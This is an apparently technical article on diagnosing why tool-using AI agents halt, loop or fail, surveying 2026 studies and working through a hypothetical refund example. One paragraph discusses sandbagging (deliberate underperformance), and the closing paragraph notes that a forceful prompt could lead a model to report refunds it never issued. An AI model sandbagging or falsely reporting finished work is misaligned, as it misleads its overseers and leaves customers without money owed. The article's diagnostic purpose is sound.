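Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when this concern appeared in the reasoning, after allowing for the model and the number of disks. The models overestimated token use by about 24% for those responses and underestimated it by 19% for the others. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But the models made their estimates after answering, so an estimate may reflect the decision to stop rather than explain it.

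All of these models are now old, and the puzzle involved no tools. Some newer evidence comes from *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), which tested models that can condense their own history during a task, with and without an instruction to consider doing so only when they had used 85% of the available space. Without the instruction, Kimi first condensed its history at a median of 29% instead of 84%, and DeepSeek at 40% instead of 83%. Claude Opus, which almost never condensed with the instruction, began at 16% without it. Condensing early discards information while there is still plenty of room for it and can contribute to loops, though it isn't itself a halt.

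### Repeating a step until a limit ends the run

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a definition of a loop that an engineer can apply directly to a trace. If a is a tool call and o its result, step t is a repeat when

(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some earlier step i

A model that checks a payment's status twice and gets "pending" and then "paid" hasn't looped, because the result changed. A loop usually ends at a turn limit, and raising the limit would probably only add more repeats.

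On programming-style tasks with many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had the full history and 57.3% when the harness summarised anything beyond 4,096 tokens. Chen and colleagues traced part of the increase to missing records. When they removed the model's latest call and its result from the history, it repeated the call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. Missing records don't explain every loop, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context.

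Across six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Loops waste steps, but a model may also loop because it is already stuck. Training Qwen3-8B to avoid loops reduced its loop rate to 6.1%, but its task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's task success from 37.7% to 44.8%.

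Agent frameworks usually have a turn limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that LangChain, a popular framework, warns that disabling the limit can cause infinite loops. A harness can also intervene before the model reaches the limit. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic data, detects a repeated call and prompts the model to summarise its work, which ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases.

### Giving up after a tool error

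In other runs, the tool returns an error and the model apologizes or suggests trying again later instead of making another call, as often happened in Zhou and colleagues' training experiment. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into tools in 1,920 trials with six models. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. Of the faults tested, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. The fair comparison for that figure is 63.3%, not 100%, because two runs without any fault agreed only that often.

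*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that the wording of a search tool's refusal affects whether an agent stops, and cites similar results for error messages. "Payment system busy, try again in 30 seconds" is therefore probably less likely to stop the agent than "Refund failed". Some frameworks also add advice when a tool fails. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery*, a plugin for Google's agent toolkit retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error.

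### Wrong termination in the ITBench runs

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines how such behaviour relates to failure in long technical tasks. The researchers analysed 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents look for the causes of faults in running computer systems. They labelled the traces with MAST, a list of 14 failure patterns that includes repeating a step, stopping too early and not recognising when to stop.

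| Model | Traces | Average share of true causes found | Failure patterns per failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Stopping at the wrong time was mainly a problem for Kimi K2. Sebin and colleagues report 46% more premature termination and 43% more failure to recognise when to stop, apparently in its failed runs compared with its successful ones. Gemini's typical mistake was finishing without checking its conclusion after it had identified the right signals.

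The researchers separated fatal errors from survivable ones by comparing how often each pattern appeared in successful and failed runs. Both kinds of wrong termination were fatal by this measure, as were losing the conversation history, drifting off the task and failing to ask for clarification. Repetition was survivable and appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. This fits the *DeLoop* results, because Chen and colleagues don't count a repeat with a new result as a loop. An agent may, for example, query the same measurement again to see whether a repair has worked.

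The division between fatal and recoverable flaws is less firm than it sounds. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the task is fully complete, and a definition like that partly guarantees its link to failure. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the most prominent fatal flaw, 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs, but later list it as recoverable. They also put actions that don't match the model's reasoning in both groups. This mismatch appeared in 92% of Kimi K2's failures, where the model often identified the right next step and then ran a different command.

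### The gap between needing a tool and calling it

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar mismatch inside the model. They tested four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If a model got a question wrong at least once, the researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it.

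The models either failed to call a tool they needed or called one they didn't need in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest rate, failing to call a necessary calculator in 39.0% of problems and calling an unnecessary one in 15.0%. Qwen3-8B mostly made unnecessary calls (38.2%) and seldom missed necessary ones (3.5%).

The test counts a tool call as necessary if the model fails even once in ten attempts without it. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so many "necessary" calls would have made little difference. Only the missing calls resemble a stalled refund, and even a very capable model can't issue a refund without the tool.

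To locate the failure, Cheng and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. If h is the list of activation values at one point in the model, a probe computes

probability = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. One probe learned to predict whether the model needed the tool, the other whether it would call it. Both often worked well, although the need was harder to read for factual questions.

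The researchers then compared the directions of the two sets of weights, using cosine similarity:

cos = (w_need · w_call) / (|w_need| |w_call|)

A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. They were fairly similar in some middle layers but almost perpendicular in the late layers at the last word of the question, where the model chooses its next output. Tracing individual questions also showed that in most mismatches, the need probe was right and the model's action went against it. The failure therefore seemed to occur between recognising the need and acting on it.

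This finding led to a partial repair. When the need probe predicted that a tool was necessary, the software forced the model to begin a tool call. Otherwise, it blocked tool calls. On new arithmetic problems, this reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4%. The method requires access to the model's activations, so organizations that use closed models can't apply it.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it as a judgment about its own limits. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the need probe is only correlational. In arithmetic, the probe may partly detect long expressions, which are harder. They found the same perpendicular directions in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they tested it on single questions, not long runs.

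### Inability, unclear requests and holding back

A model that stops before the refund call may be unable to make the call. It may have the ability, but the request may fail to draw it out. Or it may hold back because it has learned not to act in what looks like this kind of situation. The three explanations predict different results when the engineer changes something:

| Change | Model can't do the step | Request doesn't draw out the ability | Model holds back |
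|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Little improvement | Large improvement | Improvement mainly if they give permission or remove an objection |
| Worked examples | Little improvement, unless they supply missing knowledge | Large improvement | Improvement mainly if they show that the action is allowed |
| More attempts | Almost all fail | Some succeed | Most stop at the same point |
| Further training | Slow gains from many examples | Fast gains from few examples | Fast gains if the training rewards going ahead |

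One correct refund call is strong evidence of ability, because a model is unlikely to produce the right order number and amount by luck. Failure is weaker evidence of inability, because even if 20 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, show how a control can rule out inability as the reason a model stops. They asked six models 500 simple questions, with and without a related tool that the question didn't need. The models answered 98.2% correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, could name the anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. Grok 4.1 Fast's score did not fall.

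Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 38.0% to 83.6% and Flash-Lite to 64.4%. Because the instruction both clarified the task and gave the models permission to answer, the gains don't show whether the models had found the request unclear or were holding back. The instruction also reduced GPT-OSS-20B's tool use on questions that needed a tool, from 94.4% to 72.4%. An example of a successful tool call earlier in the conversation recovered 410 of the 1,056 lost answers but lost 232 others.

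When a model has misjudged the problem, telling it what is wrong helps more than giving it more attempts. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) compared the two after failures caused by faulty tools, giving models either a hint about what was wrong or ten more rounds. GPT-5.4-mini reached 84.0% accuracy with the hint and 52.0% with the extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% and 53.5%. The models could often work around the fault but had trouble identifying it.

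Training results also need a control. Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on correct puzzle solutions, filtered to exclude those whose reasoning mentioned running out of room. Its accuracy on a different task, finding short paths through a small grid, rose from 3.3% to 30.0%. Training on all correct solutions raised it to 23.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the filtering. Filtering mattered more on the five-disk puzzle, where accuracy was 83.3% with it and 46.7% without it.

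A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Summarising earlier work, Paturi and colleagues write that capable models can do this, but that researchers have seen it only in models instructed or fine-tuned to do so. Smyth and colleagues note that studies of strategic deception give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. Neither paper reports a model that stopped an ordinary business task to hide its ability. A single trace probably can't rule out sandbagging, but the more common causes can explain a stalled refund.

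### Why the model's stated reason is weak evidence

A model's explanation of why it stopped is more generated text and may have little to do with the cause. Flash-Lite responded that it could only provide weather information, and the models in the puzzle study cited limits they hadn't reached. Cheng and colleagues first asked their models to answer yes or no to whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.1-8B answered no for all 817 factual questions, although by the study's measure it needed a tool for about 28% of them. Asking also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B reversed its choice of whether to call the calculator in 49% of the arithmetic problems.

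An engineer can still test the reason an assistant gives for stopping. Suppose the assistant declines to refund a 45-day-old order and cites the 30-day return period. The engineer can change the delivery date in a test copy to 12 days ago and replay the step several times. If the refund now goes through, the date was the cause and the assistant was right to stop. If the assistant declines again and gives a different reason, the return period wasn't the only obstacle, and the engineer should keep looking.

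## Finding the first error in a long run

Changing one fact and replaying a step works when the engineer knows which step to change. That step can be hard to find in a long run, because the run can go wrong early and continue normally for many steps before it halts.

Suppose a customer's card has expired, so the shop's assistant refunds her by bank transfer. Her returns form gives an account number ending in 4417.

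| Step | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms the customer's identity | Confirmed |
| 2 | Finds the order | Headphones, 89.00 |
| 3 | Opens the returns form and saves the account number | Saved, ending in 4471 |
| 4 | Checks the returns policy | Refund allowed |
| 5 | Asks the warehouse about the parcel | Arrived |
| 6 | Calculates the amount | 89.00 |
| 7 | Creates a refund record | Created |
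| 8 | Prepares the payment | Ready |
| 9 | Sends the payment to the bank | Rejected: no such account |
| 10 | Tells the customer that the bank can't process the refund | Run ends |

The model swapped two digits at step 3, so the bank was right to reject the payment. Sending the same payment again would fail every time. Someone who read only the last two lines might blame the bank or the payment tool.

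An engineer can find this error by hand by searching backwards from the rejected call to the step where its account number first appears, then comparing that number with the form. This works when the model has copied a wrong value from step to step, but a missing check or a misunderstood request may leave no text to search for. The error can also occur much more than six steps before it becomes visible. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50.

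### What counts as the decisive step

As a formula, the decisive step is:

t* = the smallest t such that step t contains an error and correcting it lets the run succeed

Without the words "contains an error", the engineer could wrongly blame step 1, because the refund would also have been completed if the assistant had asked the customer to type in her account number at that step.

The model might have saved the run either by copying the number correctly at step 3 or by comparing it with the form again at step 8. Under the definition, the first error is at step 3, but the shop may gain more from a check at step 8, which would also catch wrong numbers from other sources.

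Some early errors do no lasting harm. If the model had opened the wrong order at step 2 and noticed before step 3, that error would not explain the halt. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the first error from which a run never recovers. Their annotators read 170 failed runs, marked the errors in each and then chose the decisive one. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system of several agents that browse the web and handle files, they marked 295 errors, or almost seven per run.

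Whether a run recovers depends on the model as well as the error. After the bank's rejection, a more capable model might reread the form and find the right number. In that case, the same error would cause one system's run to fail but only briefly delay another's.

Researchers differ on which error to look for. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, generally marks the first mistake. Barke and colleagues found a run in it that recovered from the marked mistake by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run failed for good only later, after an agent invented a file path. Bi and colleagues instead choose the error that best explains the bad outcome, which can come later in the same chain of events. A method that follows one definition will lose points on data labelled under another.

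Labelling by hand is slow. The annotators for *AGENTRX* spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average run and 62.5 hours in total. Three of them labelled 30 runs independently and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). However, that figure seems to measure agreement on the type of error, and two people can agree on the type while choosing different steps.

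### The low scores on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 126 from systems assembled by software and the rest from systems built by hand. The benchmark includes three methods for finding the decisive step with a language model. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace and picks a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads from the beginning and judges each step in light of the earlier ones. In binary search, it chooses which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats the process on that half.

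Bi and colleagues (2026) reran these methods with GPT-4o, without giving it the correct answer to the original task. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) did the same. Both studies counted GPT-4o's answer as correct only if it named the exact step.

| Method | Assembled by software: Nguyen-Thanh | Assembled by software: Bi | Built by hand: Nguyen-Thanh | Built by hand: Bi |
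|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14.8% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 20.6% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Binary search | 22.2% | not tested | 4.6% | not tested |

The two reruns differ on which method is better. On the systems assembled by software, reading step by step scored about 6 points higher in one rerun and slightly lower in the other. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the runs, so their figures for hand-built systems come from about 29 runs.

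GPT-4o is now an old model. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.516 for GPT-5.5 and 0.373 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the 126 runs, each from a single pass. Its scoring may differ from the table's, but newer models make the original results out of date.

Exact scoring also gives no credit for naming a nearby step. In Bi and colleagues' rerun, the all-at-once method named a step within three steps of the right one in 69.8% of the runs from systems assembled by software. These runs are fairly short, though, so the seven steps that count as close may cover much of a run.

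Some answers that miss the error by one step may only reflect a different way of counting steps. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested eight models on 400 short artificial traces. The models named the exact step of the error 9% to 15% of the time, but came within one step 77% to 94% of the time. One likely reason is that some models name the step where the agent made the wrong decision, while others name the next step, where the result reveals it. These rates may not apply to real runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the traces and the reference answers, and no person validated a sample. Engineers can reduce the counting problem by giving a tool call and its result the same step number, and can allow for it by also reading the steps just before and after the one a diagnostic tool names.

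### Sorting errors by type

A taxonomy gives each error a label from a fixed list. MAST, the list behind the ITBench analysis, has 14 labels in three groups:

- System design: ignoring the task's instructions, ignoring an agent's role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not knowing when to stop.
- Work between agents: restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against the stated reasoning.
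- Checking: stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or not at all, and checking it wrongly.

Bi and colleagues use ten labels and group them by where the error appears:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Using wrong or misleading context, not following instructions, lacking essential information, overlooking earlier information |
| Control flow | Continuing after the task is complete, stopping too early, repeating steps without reason |
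| Action | Acting against the reasoning, calling a tool incorrectly, a tool failing as it runs |

In the bank transfer, the misread number is a reasoning error and the rejected payment is an action error. If the engineer labels only the last error, the shop will work on action errors when it should be working on reasoning errors.

MAST has no label for a guard that blocks a run, an invalid tool call or a service that is down. Barke and colleagues use nine categories that cover all three. A guard or an access restriction was the decisive failure in 20.5% of their Magentic-One runs but in none of their 39 retail runs from τ-bench. System failures caused 14.3% of the failed runs of Flash, which diagnoses incidents in cloud services. Misreading a tool's output, as in the bank transfer, was common in every group of runs, at 20.5% to 34.1%. A shop can't infer its own mix of failures from these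 figures, but misread tool output is a sensible place to start looking.

Language models are still poor at assigning these labels. On the τ-bench runs, GPT-5 chose the right category 30.8% of the time on its own and 47.0% with AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' diagnostic system. In the two versions for which they give a breakdown, it never recognised the runs that failed because the user hadn't supplied enough information, although these made up a third of the total. Bi and colleagues' system reached 45.9% on their own data, compared with 18.2% for a plain request to GPT-5.1. They counted an answer as correct if any of the proposed labels matched.

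A list of labels in the prompt also makes the task easier. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri removed the list and asked for a free description, agreement with the reference labels fell by 14 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that drop may come from the software that translated the descriptions back into labels. Still, a model that picks the right label from a list of nine may be unable to diagnose the error without the list.

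Counts from different teams can be hard to combine even when the teams cite the same scheme. *AgentAtlas* presents its nine categories as AgentRx's with minor changes in wording, but it adds looping and trust in malicious content and has no category for guards.

### Asking a language model to find the error

A language model that reads a trace and names the error acts as a *judge*. On a long trace, a judge may settle on a plausible error before reading the evidence that would rule it out. Raj and colleagues gave judges access to all the files from a run. After each judge's first answer, they asked it three times to challenge that answer and open any files it hadn't read.

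| Data | Median length in tokens | What the judge had to identify | GPT-5.5, before and after | Opus 4.8, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, 50 runs | 286,000 | Type of the first consequential error | 0.356, 0.569 | 0.471, 0.608 |
| TRAIL, 148 runs | 100,000 | Place and type of the errors | 0.143, 0.207 | 0.133, 0.152 |
| TELBench, 33 runs | 39,000 | Earliest harmful passage | 0.182, 0.242 | 0.091, 0.152 |
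| AgentRx's τ-bench runs, 29 | 7,200 | Decisive step | 0.310, 0.241 | 0.414, 0.379 |
| Who&When, 126 runs | 2,400 | Responsible agent and decisive step | 0.516, 0.437 | 0.373, 0.349 |

The extra searching helped on long traces but hurt on short ones. With a short trace, the judge had usually read everything before its first answer, so the later requests only pressured it to change that answer. Some of the differences are tiny, with each gain on TELBench amounting to two runs and Opus 4.8's loss on the τ-bench runs amounting to one. The evidence from TRAIL is firmer because the researchers repeated the Opus 4.8 test there, and searching did better all four times.

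As a control, the judges also reconsidered their answers without being told to read more. On the longest traces, Opus 4.8 then scored only 0.479, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.569, the same as with searching. More evidence therefore seems to have helped Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.5 seems to have needed only to reconsider. A majority vote of four separate answers did worse than asking once. On TRAIL, it lowered Opus 4.8's score on a second measure from 0.482 to 0.430 and cost $6.52 per trace, compared with $3.43 for searching.

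The judge's instructions include a rule for assigning blame. If the environment was broken, the grader (the program that decides whether a run succeeded) was wrong, a tool was bad or an instruction got lost, the failure "stays a non-model fault even if the agent also stumbled". Suppose the returns form reached the model with two digits already swapped, and the model then handled the bank's rejection badly. Under this rule, the form is the cause. Training the model to recover better might help it complete some refunds, but the next customer's form would still arrive with errors. The fault in the environment has to be established, though, because otherwise the rule would excuse any mistake by the model.

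One run shows how easily a judge can misidentify the first error. An assistant had to schedule an event, email a friend about it and act on his reply. It waited 180 seconds, received nothing and stopped. The judge first decided that the wait had lasted about three real seconds and blamed the model for giving up too soon. It then found from a configuration file and a console log that the simulated clock had run for the full 180 seconds. The environment had never delivered a reply, so the judge changed its verdict.

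When human annotators had traced a failure to a defect in the test itself, Opus 4.8 identified the defect in 5% of cases in its first answer and 50% after one request to search further. It never wrongly reported a defect in a test in either round. An engineer who shows a judge model only the conversation and asks once will probably miss most of these defects.

### Checking each step against rules

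AgentRx gives the judge more to work with by testing the steps first. For the bank transfer, it would proceed roughly like this:

1. Convert the logs from all the components into one format.
2. Write general rules from the tool schemas and, if there is one, the company's policy. For example, every payment needs an order number.
3. At each step, write more rules from what has happened so far. Once the returns form has arrived, any account number that the assistant saves must appear on it.
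4. Test each rule wherever it applies, with ordinary code or a language model, and record every violation with the evidence.
5. Give the trace, the violations and a checklist of failure types to a judge, which chooses the first violation that is enough to explain the failure. The judge may overrule the list.

The rule about the account number would be broken at step 3, six steps before the bank rejected the payment. The next table gives the share of runs in which GPT-5 named the exact decisive step, with and without this help.

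| Failed runs | Median number of steps | Judge alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Magentic-One, 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Nine task types from earlier datasets, 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Flash, 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves on earlier work by an average of 75%. This is a relative gain over an adapted Who&When method, which found 18.8% of the decisive steps on τ-bench. Compared with a judge using the same model, the gain is between 2 and 13 percentage points. The last column slightly overstates AgentRx's performance because the best version differs from one set of runs to another. On Flash, the best version used only the checklist, without any generated rules, and with a median of three steps, a guess would often be right.

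A diagnosis cost $0.18 with the cheaper version of AgentRx and $0.05 with the judge alone. Either costs far less than 20 minutes of an engineer's time, so the price matters mainly to a company that wants to analyse every failed run.

Rules can also lead the judge to report a symptom instead of the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the agent in charge planned the rest of its work as if it had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. Much later, at step 51, a content policy blocked a request. The judge relied on the evidence about the block and reported a guard as the cause. The violation was real, but removing that guard would not have supplied the missing PDF.

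Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, try to correct for this by considering each step's position. They study workflows assembled from ready-made steps on platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n. Their method treats a step as more suspicious if it breaks many rules, and also if it comes early, since an early error can affect everything after it. Favoring early steps would help with the PDF, but it could also lead the method to blame too early a step when a run went wrong near the end.

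Bi and colleagues run a separate check for each of their ten failure types and then choose among the candidates. To test this method, they made successful runs fail by inserting an error into each, which produced 303 failed runs with a known cause. With GPT-5.1, their method found the exact step in 31.4% of these runs, compared with 3.3% for the all-at-once method and 1.3% for reading step by step. On Who&When's hand-built systems, it found 22.4%, slightly less than the 24.1% for reading step by step.

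Bi and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the different definitions of a decisive step. Another possible reason is that they built the 303 runs around the same ten types that the method checks for. Inserted errors have the advantage that nobody has to guess the right answer, but they may be easier to recognise than the errors a system makes by itself.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

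If the shop has many runs of the same task, it can look for actions that occur mainly in the failed ones. Programmers have long used this idea, called *spectrum-based fault localisation*, to find the lines of code that run mostly in failed tests. One common measure is the Ochiai score:

score = f / √(F × (f + s))

Here f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, F is the total number of failed runs, and s is the number of successful runs that contain the action. The score is 1 if the action occurs in every failed run and no successful one.

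Suppose the shop has 10 failed and 50 successful refunds. In 8 of the failed runs and 5 of the successful ones, the assistant read an account number from a scanned form. It looked up the order in all 10 failed runs, but also in 45 of the successful ones:

- Reading a scanned form: 8 / √(10 × 13) ≈ 0.70
- Looking up the order: 10 / √(10 × 55) ≈ 0.43

A simple count of failed runs would put the order lookup first. The Ochiai score puts it second because nearly every refund, successful or not, includes one.

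The score has no fixed threshold for suspicion. If the shop had collected 500 successful runs with the same proportions, the scanned form would score only 0.33 and the order lookup 0.15. The ranking would stay the same, so the engineer should use the ranking, not the score.

A more serious problem is that symptoms can score as high as causes. If the assistant apologises in all 10 failed runs and in no successful one, the apology scores a perfect 1. The engineer can leave out everything that happens after the first visible sign of trouble, but a symptom may also come before it. Scanned forms might also score high for another reason, such as that customers who send them tend to have older orders. The engineer therefore has to treat high-scoring items as possible causes and test them.

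How the engineer defines an action also matters. "Called the save tool" would probably occur in every run, so the engineer would learn nothing from it, while "saved account 4471" would occur in only one. "Read an account number from a scanned form" is between the two in specificity, but someone has to think of defining the action that way.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a language model's internal activations instead of such descriptions. Their method, SOAP, can learn what ordinary steps look like from failed runs because most steps in those runs are ordinary. It then gives each step of a new run an error score. The highest-scoring step is often a consequence of the first error rather than the error itself, because every later step works with damaged information. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12, then made more errors while trying to recover.

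SOAP corrects for this by passing some of the suspicion backwards:

new score of step i = its own score + γ × average score of the later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to steps that depend strongly on step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the rejected payment at step 9 scores 0.8, the misread number at step 3 scores 0.4, and only step 9 depends on step 3. If γ = 0.6 and we ignore the closing message, step 3's score rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, which is higher than step 9's. SOAP estimates dependence from the model's attention, the weight it gives to earlier text as it processes later text. Attention only approximates cause and effect.

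The following results show how often each method identified the exact decisive step, always using the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. OAT is a similar method that learns from successful runs, and ErrorProbe prompts the model to analyse the trace and verify its answer.

| Test data | OAT | ErrorProbe | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled by software | 16.7% | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| Who&When, built by hand | 10.1% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
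| CORRECT-Error | 56.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 15.4% | 23.3% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 18.8% | 20.3% | 23.2% |

This is real progress on Who&When compared with GPT-4o's scores in the reruns, and it comes from a much smaller model. The progress doesn't extend to every test set, since ErrorProbe with GPT-4o reached 28.3% on the last one. Some test sets are also very small. The 34.5% is about 10 of 29 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 53%. SOAP learns without labelled steps, but the researchers used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings, so a team copying the method would still have to label some runs by hand.

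### Replaying the run with one step changed

Each of these methods identifies a suspected error, which can be tested by replaying the run. DoVer, a debugging method from 2025, edits a message or plan at the suspected step, lets the system continue from there, and records whether the task now succeeds or at least gets further. It is evaluated by whether the change helped rather than whether the step matches a human label, because several different changes can fix the same run.

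For the bank transfer, the engineer would correct the saved number at step 3 and let the assistant continue from step 4. Steps 4 to 10 have to run again because the recorded versions may still contain the old number. The engineer also needs a control that continues from step 4 with the wrong number, since some runs may recover by themselves. If the control started from step 3, the model might copy the number correctly the second time.

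| Change | Successful replays in a hypothetical test |
|---|---|
| None, wrong number kept | 4 of 20 |
| Number corrected at step 3 | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong number kept, but compared with the form before step 8 | 17 of 20 |

Correcting the number raises the success rate from 20% to 90%, so the error at step 3 was a cause of the halt, although some runs succeed despite it. Adding the comparison works about as well, so the table doesn't show which repair is better. With either one, the system would probably have completed the refund.

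AgenTracer, another method from 2025, uses replay to produce training data. It replaces steps in failed runs with corrected ones to see which replacement makes the run succeed, and it inserts errors into successful runs. A smaller model then learns from these examples to identify the decisive step directly, so the shop wouldn't need to replay each new failure. The steps it identifies on an unfamiliar system are again only candidates.

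Testing every step of a 40-step run by replay, with five continuations from each corrected step, would take 3,900 new steps. It makes more sense to pick two or three candidate steps with a method that needs less computation, then replay only those. Ma and colleagues also screen each proposed repair against their rules before they run it. Their system repaired 71.3% of the failed workflows in their tests, which they report as 11.9% to 27.6% better than the other methods they tried. A successful repair is useful, but it doesn't prove the diagnosis, because a repair can work without correcting the first error. The added comparison in the table, for example, works without changing step 3.

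Some runs can't be replayed in the live system. If the bank had accepted the wrong number and paid a stranger, a replay could send a second payment. A test copy avoids this, but recorded answers can stand in for the bank only as long as the assistant makes the same calls as before. Once the engineer corrects the account number, step 9 becomes a new call with no recorded answer, so someone has to decide what the test bank will reply. If it accepts every number except 4471, the replay will succeed whether or not the corrected number belongs to a real account. If the bank has an account-verification service, checking the number there would be better evidence.

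## Confirming the cause and testing the repair

Correcting the account number in the replays raised the success rate from 20% to 90%, so wrong account numbers probably caused the shop's failed bank transfers. Suppose the shop concludes that the assistant misreads scanned returns forms, and has customers type the number into a web form instead. The next 20 refunds go through, but they might have gone through anyway, perhaps because the provider updated its model that week or because those customers had clear handwriting.

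### Removing the cause and putting it back

An engineer can treat a cause as confirmed when removing it ends the halt, restoring it brings the halt back, and nothing else has changed. Programmers have long used this test. UNSW's *If You Didn't Fix It, It Ain't Fixed*, a page of debugging advice, recommends removing the fix to check that the bug returns. It also recommends applying the fix to a clean copy of the program, because debugging code can hide a fault. For the shop, a clean copy means the live set-up without the instructions and logging the engineer added during the search.

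The engineer could run the same 20 saved refunds three times against a test copy of the payment system:

| Batch | Returns form | Halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scanned | 8 of 20 |
| 2 | Typed | 0 of 20 |
| 3 | Scanned | 9 of 20 |

If the form made no difference, all eight halts in batches 1 and 2 would fall in batch 1 about once in 600 tests. Batch 3 makes a coincidence in timing unlikely, because if the provider had fixed the problem between batches 1 and 2, the scanned forms would have worked in batch 3 too. Old Dominion University teaches its programming students not to trust that an error is gone if they can't explain why it went away.

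The result also depends on what the engineer counts as success. If the bank stopped checking account numbers, the halts would end, and they would return when the checks resumed, but in the meantime refunds would go to strangers. Debugging slides from the University of Washington (2014) similarly note that a programmer may have understood only a symptom. The engineer should therefore check both that the run finished and that the money reached the right customer.

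When nobody can restore the suspected cause, as with the original classifier in the "hello!" sessions, that cause can be probable but not confirmed.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that automates much of this test. The software runs an agent with its real tools and records every tool result. It then repeats the run with one result changed, for example to a timeout, and runs it a third time with the same change and the proposed repair. It confirms the repair only if every check that failed in the second run passes in the third.

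With automatic retries, the weakest of five agents, which used a Llama model, passed all 10 timeout cases instead of 3. No repair helped much with out-of-date data, where the agent still passed only 3 or 4 of 10 cases. The test design favours retries because it alters only one result, so the second attempt reaches a working tool. An agent can also pass a timeout case by honestly reporting the failure, so the 10 passes may include unfinished tasks.

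### Repairs that hide the fault

Retries are a reasonable repair for brief faults, but they can hide a worsening one. Suppose 20% of calls to the refund tool fail, independently of one another. With two retries, only 0.8% of refunds halt, and the tool seems fine. If the failure rate later rises to 60%, 21.6% of refunds will halt. An engineer who had counted failed first attempts would have noticed the rising failure rate earlier.

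A fallback can also complete the refund while the guard still fires on every request. The engineer therefore has to turn the fallback off when testing whether a new wording has stopped the guard from firing when it shouldn't.

Changing the prompt may only move the halt to a later step. If the assistant used to stop and ask for confirmation, telling it not to ask will get it past that step, but the payment tool may then reject the refund because no person approved it. A stronger instruction, such as "always complete the refund", could even lead the model to report refunds it hasn't issued. The log would then show no halts, even though customers were still waiting for their money.

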